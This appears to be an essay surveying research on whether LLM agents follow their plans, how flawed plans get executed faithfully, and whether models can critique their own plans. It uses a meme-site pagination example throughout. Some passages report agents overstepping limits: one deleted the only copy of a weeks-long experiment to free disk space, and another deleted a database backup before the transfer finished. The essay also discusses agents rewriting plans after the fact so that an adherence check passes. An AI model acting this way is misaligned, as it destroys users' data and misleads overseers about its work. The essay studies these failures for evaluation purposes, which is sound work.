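An adherence check works poorly when an agent improves on its plan. Suppose the agent building numbered pages had planned to divide the number of memes by 20 and round up, but then finds in the server's code that the server already returns the correct number of pages. It uses that number instead. The site correctly shows three links, but the agent has omitted a planned step, just as it would have if it had forgotten to round up.

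The adherence judge's prompt allows a run to get the top score despite departures from the plan if the agent explicitly justified them and unforeseen outside factors caused them. But under the same prompt, omitting a planned task "always counts as a failure of adherence", whatever the effect on the final output. If outside factors lead an agent to drop a step and it explains why, both rules apply and the judge has to choose between them.

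In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own plans as text and tested whether they carried out every step in order, with extra actions allowed in between. According to the paper's summary, 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks passed, and one model passed only 12% on coding tasks. But people find it difficult to judge whether a run followed its plan too. When two people labelled 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand, their agreement was weak (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

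Many of the departures did no harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of the ALFWorld tasks but kept to its plan in only 27% of runs. So at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without following the plan as written, and a strict check would have rejected them.

This doesn't mean agents should depart from their plans freely. Oota and colleagues also compared a program that held the agent to a fixed plan with one that let it revise the remaining steps as it worked. On ALFWorld, revising worked better for all three models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the fixed plan worked better for two of the three. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) also found that coding agents tend to resolve more problems when they follow a standard plan.

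Departures from a plan matter more when someone else is relying on it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 11.5% of the reports concerned agents that departed from an expected course, such as a plan they had agreed with the user. Only 1.8% concerned bad plans, and 0.5% concerned a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of reports, not failure rates. A user who has read the plan can easily see that the agent departed from it, whereas a failure to adapt may look like a bad result.

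*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which every action that a revision changes carries a penalty, because a supervisor may have approved the old plan or other agents may depend on it. If making a new plan requires no resources, that penalty is the only reason to keep a worse one. By this reasoning, an agent can drop a step from a private to-do list without penalty, but it should tell the developer before dropping a step the developer approved.

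A sensible remedy is to have the agent revise its plan openly and then check the work against the revised plan, as the adherence judge of Jia and colleagues does. This prevents false alarms about departures that the agent wrote into the plan first. However, an agent that rewrites the plan afterwards to match what it did will always pass. Recording when each revision was made closes this loophole, but the agent can still make a bad revision before it acts.

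Whether a revision is good depends on the goal. If the server's page count assumes 50 memes per page, using that count is a mistake even if the agent openly announces the change, but an adherence check would pass the revision. In the Goal-Plan-Action framework, the Plan Quality judge examines what prompted a revision and whether the new plan addresses it.

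## Flawed plans that are carried out faithfully

A check against the plan can expose a flaw in the plan only if the flaw disrupts the work, for example by stopping the agent partway through. If the agent can complete every step of a flawed plan, its work can pass the check without meeting the goal.

### Flaws that surface and flaws that run cleanly

Suppose the agent building numbered pages for the meme site plans to use a pagination library that it wrongly believes the project already includes. The program stops with an error when the agent's code tries to load the library, so the agent can't complete the step, and a check against the plan finds a mismatch. The agent can carry out the plan to "round down" without running into such an error, so the check passes.

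In automated planning, each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which it makes true. A plan works if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goal holds after the last action. The plan with the missing library fails the first requirement. The plan that rounds down meets the first but fails the second, and a checker can detect that failure only with a statement of the goal that is correct where the plan is wrong.

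*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four language models, given short problems of this kind that needed 2 to 30 actions, failed to reach the goal in most cases. The most frequent failure was attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold. A program can block such actions, as the paper recommends. But agents that could have inspected the state of the world before acting often didn't. They also rarely recognised that a problem had no solution, even though their instructions mentioned the possibility. Performance depended mainly on the underlying model, so stronger models should plan better than these four.

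A formal planning problem rejects every action whose preconditions fail, but real computer systems are more permissive. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves data to a new database and deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. The database allows this. If the transfer succeeds, the flaw may never be noticed, and if it fails, there is no backup to restore.

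Even when a plan check detects a flaw, it shows only that a planned step did not happen. An agent that mistyped the name of an existing library would get the same result as one that planned to use a missing library, although the first should correct the name and the second needs a different plan. In one run that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent had to find out what customers said about a brush from Sephora. It was already on an online shop's site, but it decided that it needed to go elsewhere to find Sephora and opened an address that produced a browser error. The agent remarked that the server might not be running, then tried the same address twice more.

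*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tests a design that makes the agent choose between repairing its work and changing its plan. The agent divides a web task into subgoals, and after each one a judge checks whether the agent has achieved it. If repeated attempts fail, the model decides whether the plan is salvageable, then either continues from the last successful subgoal or writes a new plan. One round of this considerably improved results on 104 tasks on live websites with three small models (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). As in Magentic-One, though, the agent does not reconsider a bad plan if its steps succeed.

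### Robots that cannot depart from the plan

Wang and colleagues studied why agents that do well on short tasks fail on long ones. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks that an agent can already do, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, and 1,995 of those runs failed.

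The robot setting is close to a pure test of planning because the agent writes its whole plan in advance, using a few kinds of action such as moving an arm to a point or closing a gripper, and the simulator then carries it out. In one run, the plan has the right arm grasp a cube, move to a second cube and grasp again without putting down the first. Checking that the arm made each planned movement would not reveal that it failed to pick up the second cube, because the plan lists only movements and doesn't include what the arm should be holding. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 93% on the shortest robot tasks to 7% on the longest.

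A database run has a similar flaw. The agent had to find several statistics about high schools in one county, including enrolment, test results, the largest school and the number of schools with high poverty. It wrote a single query that counts the high-poverty schools. This answers only one part of the question, but an agent that had planned only this query would find its plan complete.

Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. It attributed 95% of the robot failures to planning errors, which is unsurprising because the agent only plans in that setting. Across all four settings, planning errors accounted for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

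These percentages overstate the share of flawed plans, because the category also includes execution slips, where the plan was sound but a single action was wrong. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because on a sample of 40 runs, two human annotators agreed less with each other (0.61, where 1 is perfect) than the model agreed with one annotator (0.84). It is also not certain which models produced the failures, because a figure caption attributes the same percentages to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

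### A score for following the plan

If an agent can carry out a flawed plan faithfully, then how closely it follows its plan should only roughly predict whether it succeeds. Liu and colleagues tested this on 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs in real software projects, using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

SWE-agent's instructions contain a four-phase plan. The agent navigates the code to find the likely cause, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails because of it, patches the code, and validates the patch by running that test and writing new ones. Liu and colleagues compared this standard plan with no plan and with six variations. The variations left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a summary of the changes, moved the patch ahead of the reproduction, or repeated the standard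 plan every five steps.

A program assigns each action to a phase. The compliance score then combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right relative order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls below 1 when the agent does something outside the plan.

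compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts on a reproduction test at step 1, starts navigating the code only at step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation come in the right order but navigation comes too late, so order is 3/4. If no action falls outside the four phases, fidelity is 1 and the score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91, even though the patch did not fix the bug.

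Another agent went straight from navigation to patching and submitted its patch untested, and that patch also failed. Its coverage is 0.5. By the same formula, its order is also 0.5, because a missing phase lowers both, and its score is 0.63.

The score can also drop when an agent takes a sensible precaution. An agent that goes through all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests gets 0.93, because those tests aren't in the plan. A bigger limitation is that the score ignores what happens within a phase. An agent can write a test for the wrong bug, patch the code until that test passes, validate the patch against the same test, and still get a perfect 1.

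### Did compliant runs succeed more often?

Under the standard plan, solved runs were significantly more compliant than unsolved ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). The difference was in the same direction for DeepSeek-V3 but could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unsolved runs were slightly more compliant, which could also be chance (p = 0.285). DeepSeek-R1's result is borderline given the four comparisons, so only Devstral-small provides firm evidence that solved runs are more compliant.

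A plausible explanation for GPT-5 mini's result is that high compliance was partly a sign of a hard bug. The model often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, whose reports already indicated where to look, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Judging any plan by comparing runs that followed it with runs that didn't has the same problem, because agents choose when to depart from the plan.

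Experiments that change the plan but keep the problems the same give better evidence. Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and a plan with one phase missing could do more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. They seem to have a habit of reproducing bugs, and the incomplete plan partly suppressed it. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which normally gave it a chance to find and correct bad patches.

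Agents followed these flawed plans, at least in part, and did worse as a result. A compliance score can't reveal that harm, because Liu and colleagues scored each run against the plan the agent had received. An agent that skipped reproduction wasn't marked down if its plan left that step out.

The size of the harm is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the largest drops in performance, but without the reproduction phase it produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 problems, and many of those runs ended early. Its drop seems to reflect trouble using the harness more than the effect of the missing step. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only slightly when the plan omitted validation, a step it tended to skip anyway.

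### When the agent's own test is wrong

In 96 cases across the four models, a model solved a problem with no plan but failed it with the standard one. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, and when Liu and colleagues repeated the runs under the standard plan, the model failed again in only 31 of those cases. They read through such cases and found a consistent pattern. The plan required the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote an incorrect test, then patched and retested repeatedly without success. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

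If the plan calls for a test that captures the bug and the agent writes a wrong test, that is a mistake in execution. But under the plan, the agent then judges the patch by that test. When the two disagree, the agent changes the patch, even though the error is in the test. Trying harder to satisfy the plan only prolongs this cycle. The agent needs some reason to doubt the test, which could come from the original bug report or a developer who can reproduce the problem by hand.

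Skipping tests is still a poor general policy, given how much the incomplete plans hurt performance. Liu and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the solutions to some of these problems in training, in which case a correct patch written without a test may come from memory. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably write better tests.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models. Liu and colleagues think reminders keep agents from drifting into side issues as error messages and file contents pile up. They recommend using compliance as a signal that might trigger a reminder or a revision of the plan, not as a target. A reminder only helps an agent follow the plan, so it would presumably help an agent follow a bad one too.

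### Plans that agents write themselves

The standard plan came with the harness. It is the same for every bug and reflects decades of debugging practice. An agent's own plan names particular files, causes and remedies, any of which may be wrong, so the benefit of following the standard plan may not carry over to plans that agents write. The score has the same limits whoever wrote the plan, because it is based on comparing actions with phases. An agent can also write a misreading of the bug report into its own plan, for example as "reproduce the bug by logging in with an expired password". The standard plan's instruction to "reproduce the bug" is too general to contain that kind of mistake.

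Oota and colleagues give a rough idea of how often agents complete their own plans and still fail. When their program held agents to a fixed plan on ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B completed every planned step in 73% of runs but solved the task in only 51.5%. At least 21% of all runs therefore completed the plan and failed, even if every solved run also completed it. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no minimum for Qwen3.6-35B, so the true share for those models could be small or large.

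When agents could revise the remaining steps, all three models completed 100% of their planned steps and solved between 55% and 66% of the tasks, so over a third of the runs finished the latest version of the plan and failed. A figure of exactly 100% for every model is suspicious and may reflect how the program counts a step as complete. Some of the failures may also come from steps that the agent completed badly. Still, a high completion figure was a poor guide to success, and the scores a judge gave the plans were hardly better (their correlation with success never exceeded 0.18).

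### How common are flawed plans?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied failure step by step in 2,518 runs. In 1,851 runs the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it repaired software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The models came from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families.

Human annotators decided whether each run contained a mistake and where the first one was. Two annotators worked independently, and their agreement on the location of the first mistake was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. For the terminal and software runs, the researchers also checked each step's correct-or-incorrect label against existing datasets. Language models then classified the mistakes that the humans had located, decided whether each one followed from an earlier mistake, and judged whether the agent had noticed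 its first mistake.

Two models sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into 78 types. The most common type was a flawed strategy, which Rahman and colleagues define as an overall approach that cannot achieve the goal. This is close to a flawed plan. The ranking is uncertain because the two models' labels agreed poorly on individual types (0.30). The labels agreed much better on ten broader families (0.66), and Rahman and colleagues base their conclusions on those. Planning and strategy made up 24% of all mistakes.

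Other studies give very different shares:

| Study | What it counted | Share due to planning |
|---|---|---:|
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | Failures that users reported | 1.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | Errors that experts marked in research runs | 5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mistakes in terminal and software runs | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | Failed runs | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Failed runs | 65% |

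Most of this spread probably comes from how the studies count. A failed run may contain dozens of mistakes, so a share of runs and a share of mistakes measure different things, and the study with the highest shares also has the broadest category. At the low end, users can report a bad plan only if they see it and recognise that it is bad. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when the project already had one. A user who skipped the review might have ended up with two working email services and noticed no problem to report.

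Aghzal and colleagues found that carrying out the steps was the main bottleneck for their web agents. GPT-5 nano's natural-language plans left out only 4% of the steps in reference plans based on human experts' annotations, although 29% of the model's own steps matched nothing in the reference plans. A check for execution slips would be more useful for agents like these than on tasks where most failures begin with a bad strategy.

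### Root mistakes and their consequences

Rahman and colleagues distinguish root mistakes, which are new errors, from cascading mistakes, which follow from earlier ones. If an agent decides to rebuild a program with a compiler that the machine doesn't have and can't install, that decision is a root mistake, and the rejected commands that follow are cascading mistakes.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root mistakes. Among reasoning mistakes, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses, 69% were root mistakes. In runs with at least one mistake, the first was a reasoning or planning mistake 46% of the time and a faulty action 24% of the time.

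The 46% is for the reasoning family, which includes misreadings of the goal and false beliefs about the code as well as flawed plans. Planning mistakes weren't especially likely to be root mistakes (46% of them were), so a bad strategy is often a response to an earlier problem.

This distinction matters for a plan check because rejected commands are easy to see. The check would show that the agent hadn't managed to build the program, and the agent might then correct its commands one at a time without ever reconsidering the compiler. Wrong beliefs about the tools and surroundings do seem to show up fairly quickly. Their share of mistakes fell from 14% in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last. Part of that fall reflects an increase in other mistakes as runs went on, but it fits the idea that a missing tool causes problems early.

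A wrong step was also much more likely after another wrong step. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after an incorrect one. In terminal work, the figures were 5% and 58%. One mistake may lead to the next, but task difficulty could also explain some of the pattern, since an agent given a task that is too hard for it will make many mistakes close together whether or not one causes another.

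### Why so few agents notice

In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. When agents did acknowledge it, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. A flaw in a plan that runs cleanly produces no error message, so the one-in-seven rate is the better guide to how often an agent will find such a flaw without help.

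Coding agents were the least likely to notice their first mistake. They missed it in 76% of cases, yet they still solved 72% of those tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to differences in feedback. A coding agent can run tests, and a failing test or an error trace shows where the code is wrong even if the agent's reasoning never identifies the earlier mistake. The agent then changes the code and reruns the test to confirm the fix. If it never says that it was wrong, the model judging the run counts the mistake as missed. Terminal tasks offered less of this feedback, so an agent could know that something was wrong but have no reliable way to tell whether it had fixed it.

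This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody varied the feedback while holding the tasks constant, so mistakes in the terminal tasks may have been harder to fix. Within each kind of work, though, the recovery rates of agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Asking an agent to reflect more on its work may therefore help little unless it can also test its corrections. The tests that helped coding agents recover checked how the code behaved, which comparing the work with the plan doesn't do.

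In 84.1% of the failed terminal and software runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. This figure depends partly on how the runs were labelled. In about 43% of failed runs the annotators found no decisive mistake, and a run whose steps are all labelled correct must end on a correct one. The annotators also judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a plan that looked reasonable but turned out to be wrong may not count as a mistake anywhere in the run. Even so, a plan check at the end is much like judging only the last step, because it would find that the agent did what it had set out to do.

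A run can pass its task's test and still contain a damaging decision. While building a project, one agent got the message "No space left on device", so it decided to free some space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The deletion worked, the build went ahead, and the benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. An audit by a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and 54% of them were in steps that the human-checked labels marked as correct.

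## Whether an agent can find the flaws in its own plan

Critiquing a plan means asking whether it would work, which an agent takes for granted when it checks its work against the plan. A critic could try the plan that rounds down on the site's 47 memes and see that it leaves out seven. This takes only the plan, the request and some arithmetic, so the critic can do it before the agent has built anything.

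Critique should generally work because many problems are much easier to check than to solve. You can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to fill in. If plans are also easier to check than to write, a model that often writes bad plans could still recognise them. But the critic is usually the model that wrote the plan. If it rounded down because it believes that the server adds leftover memes to the last page, it will probably still believe that when it reviews the plan.

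### The case for self-critique in 2023

Two methods from 2023 made self-critique popular. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails at a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Both papers reported improvements. The Self-Refine paper claimed that a model can often give itself useful feedback even when its first attempt falls short.

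Reflexion is weaker evidence than it looks that an agent can find flaws in its own plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny et al., 2025) notes that such methods often relied on an oracle, a source of correct feedback on whether an attempt succeeded. An agent told that its attempt failed only has to explain the failure, which is easier than detecting it.

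### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 check its own solutions without an oracle, on problems whose solutions a program can check. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked it whether the solution was correct. If it said no, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program that never misjudges a solution did the checking.

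In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but disguises them by renaming the actions and properties. The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 problems of each kind.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks and reports the first error | Program checks, no feedback, up to 15 attempts |
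|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Performance fell most on graph colouring, in which the model must give each point one of a few colours so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. Checking a solution means comparing the colours at the ends of each line. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms cited many lines that did not exist. So when the system found a right answer, it usually discarded it, kept guessing and ran out of rounds on a worse one. GPT-4's verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been correct 76.4% of the time, because 382 of the 500 were wrong.

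If the critic shared the planner's errors, it should have accepted bad work, but here it rejected good work. In Blocksworld, the verdicts were more balanced (GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones), and self-critique raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The paper's general claim that performance collapses under self-critique is therefore too strong. Performance did collapse in graph colouring, but it fell by only two problems out of 100 in the Game of 24 and improved on one of the two planning tests.

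The gains from the program are much firmer evidence. Most of the improvement remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again, with the program reliably judging each attempt. Naming the first error helped a lot only in Blocksworld. Some later designs still identify errors for the model. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), a formal validator locates the failure and a trained model repairs that part of the plan.

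### Tracing a plan step by step

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied to these results. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, and taking a vote among five critiques of each plan raised it to 89.3%. With a perfect checker in place of self-critique, the rate was 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 68% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%.

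Much of the difference seems to come from the instructions. The critic received the formal rules of Blocksworld and had to check the plan one action at a time, looking up each action's preconditions, deciding whether they held and writing out the resulting state. Suppose a plan says to pick up block A, put it on block B and then pick up B. After the second action, the critic writes down that A is on B. The rules only allow picking up a block with nothing on top, so the third action fails.

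On a harder set with up to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions in stages. The full version raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. A prompt that left out the rules and only asked the model to evaluate the plan step by step raised it from 56.1% to 57.5%, which could be chance. For the meme site, then, "trace this plan with 47 memes" is a far better instruction than "review your plan".

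The critic's task was unusually easy, though. The prompt contained every rule and the exact goal, so finding a flaw only required checking the plan carefully against them. Even so, the most common remaining error was accepting a bad plan.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* found that a critic with less information did not help the agents. Before each action, a second call to the same model read the same history as the agent and approved or rejected the proposal, but it could not look up the current state of the world. Actions with unmet preconditions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. Each rejection also counted toward a limit on moves, and 15% of attempts ran out of moves with the critic, against 0.6% without it. The models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, and models trained to reason at length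 may do better. But a critic that can't open the project's files will have the same trouble telling whether the pagination library is there.

### Errors that the planner and the critic share

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Six small vision models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how often each model accepted wrong answers in general and how often each wrong answer was accepted in general. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

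When Jin and colleagues hid the model's first answer and had it start afresh on questions it had got wrong, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Asking it a narrower question worked somewhat better. The model named a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, looked only for that feature, and decided based on what it saw. This removed 24% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12% of the right ones. Small models reading scans differ greatly from a large model reviewing a software plan, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than the percentages.

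Models may miss their own errors partly because they don't look for them, even when they could recognise them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. On average, 14 models without reasoning training recovered from the error only about a third as often when it appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. It might therefore help to show the plan to a new session as somebody else's work, roughly as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes.

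But most planted errors are ones the model would not have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and presented them as somebody else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These rates are more relevant to a flawed plan, since the agent wrote the flaw itself. A new session can fix inattention, but it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how servers handle leftover memes.

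The broadest comparison is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), which covers 37 models and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and mathematics to general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from unrelated families. The paper scores each pairing by its "verifier gain":

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

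By this measure, the plan check in the earlier count of 1,000 runs has a gain of 7.4 points, because 87.4% of the accepted runs were good, compared with 80% of all runs. The gain is also the expected rise in the share of good answers if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts one.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from having a model from the same family check them, and most from having an unrelated model do it. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers. Being better at solving problems didn't help a model check its own answers, and stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family.

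One fairly benign reason a model gains little from rechecking its work is that it has already checked while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So a small gain shows only that the model can't find most of the errors left at the end, and it may have caught others earlier. Running the same check ten times won't help much either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that there is a limit to how much repeated checks can help when they tend to miss the same errors.

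Checking also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual questions, where judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A plan contains both kinds of claim. An agent can use arithmetic to check whether rounding down loses seven memes, but it needs to know about the server to judge whether the server's page count assumes 50 memes per page.

### Training a model to check

If solving and checking are partly separate skills, perhaps developers should train checking directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half the solutions in each batch it judged were correct.

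The researchers then tested both copies on solutions by a different model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged 45.6% of these correctly before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to check. For the largest, with 7 billion, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so learning to check was only slightly better than learning to solve. Learning to check also taught the models to solve. After this training, the largest model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and used about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve, which averaged 38.9%. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave an average of 40.3%.

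This is encouraging, but the training depends on knowing the right answers, which mathematics problems come with. Nobody has an answer key for whether a plan suits what a particular developer wants, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to planning.

### Household and robot plans

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, by Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), tests critique on plans for household chores. A judge model goes through a list of actions line by line and marks steps to remove or steps that are missing. A planner model applies the corrections, and the two repeat this up to five times. The judge typically catches three kinds of flaw:

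- redundant steps, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task
- contradictory steps, such as switching off a microwave before anyone has switched it on
- missing steps, as when the plan slices the bread but never assembles the sandwich

In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 93% of its flags were correct. A simple rule-based program found 22% of the errors. With repeated rounds, the best pairing found 90%, but only 80% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 in both roles had the best balance, finding 89% of the errors with 99% of its flags correct. The judges had more trouble when related steps were far apart, such as when an object was picked up early and used much later. One judge also removed the second plate from a plan to set a table, apparently because the action looked like a repeat.

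These results are limited evidence about self-critique because the plans were records of people doing chores in a simulator, not the models' own. The study also doesn't test how well a model interprets a goal. The judge is given the goal in its prompt and has to decide whether each action serves it, so if the stated goal is to make coffee but the person wanted tea, a flawless coffee plan passes. One of the planner's prompts even has it infer the goal from the context and the actions, and a goal inferred from a plan will tend to agree with that plan, whatever the person wanted.

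*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) comes closer to self-critique, because in one version Llama 3.2 1B checked robot plans it had written. The system first turns the task description into a logical formula, then has a model examine each action alongside its neighbours. Errors were counted by comparing the plans with reference plans. With Llama as the checker, average ordering errors per plan fell from 16.5 to 15.1, while missing actions rose from 10.3 to 11.2. With Claude as the checker, ordering errors fell to 9.5, but missing actions barely changed, at 10.2.

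The small model was poor at both planning and checking, so we can't tell whether it failed because it was checking its own work. The missing actions are harder to dismiss, since even the stronger checker barely reduced them. Noticing that two steps are in the wrong order is easier than thinking of a missing one. However, the count is crude because it treats any difference from one reference plan as an error, even if the robot could do the chore another way.

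### Criticising a plan before acting on it

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests critique on plans that agents wrote for themselves. After the agent writes a plan, the model compares it with a short list of common planning errors and revises it before acting. If the work stalls later, the agent writes a new plan, which goes through the same critique.

The list of errors came from earlier runs on other question sets. The researchers ran each question three times and kept the questions that had both successful and failed attempts. A model then compared those attempts to identify errors, and the researchers narrowed the results by hand to three: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially.

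The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 on 165 GAIA questions, using Hugging Face's agent framework.

| Version | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|
| Original agent | 46.1% |
| With Reflexion | 49.7% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without replanning during the run | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

The full version of PreFlect raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 59.4%. With GPT-4.1, its runs cost about 18% more than the original agent's. Without the list, PreFlect beat Reflexion and Self-Refine by only one question. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the critic what to look for, which is a form of outside help because that knowledge came from runs whose outcomes the researchers knew.

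In one run, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch the banner image from an internet archive. The critique was that its browsing tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's source text instead, found a link to a glossary of the symbols and answered correctly. Checking the work against the plan would not have revealed this problem until the image failed to load.

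The critic flagged 74% of the plans it saw. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't report how many of those complaints were justified, and some of the flagged plans would presumably have worked anyway. The most common complaint, making up 65% of the flagged flaws, was a failure to check conditions stated in the question, so the information needed to find these flaws was already in the request.

### What rereading the request can add

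Rereading helps most when the plan leaves out part of the request. If the developer asks for "numbered pages, newest memes first" and the plan never mentions sorting, a critic that checks the plan against each phrase of the request should catch the omission. The same model can act as the critic, because it interpreted the request correctly and only left part of it out.

The same model may well read "could we paginate?" as infinite scroll again, but an unrelated model has a better chance of reading it differently. A critic could also consider what people usually mean. If most developers who ask for pagination want numbered pages, the critic should object to infinite scroll, or at least point out that "paginate" could mean either.

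No critic can recover a fact that has left no trace in what it sees. Suppose two developers have identical projects with 47 memes, and both type "200 memes on each" when describing their pages. One wants 200 and the other meant to type 20. The critic sees the same request, files and plan in both cases, so it is exactly as likely to approve the plan for both developers. If it gives both plans the same verdict, it will be wrong about one of them. A better critic can judge which number is more likely, perhaps by noticing that page numbers are pointless if all 47 memes fit on one page, but it is still guessing what the developer meant.

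An agent can look up some facts that are missing from its context. For example, it can count the memes in a database or test what a server returns. A critic with tools should check such facts before it approves a plan that depends on them. When only the developer knows the answer, the most useful thing the critic can do is ask.

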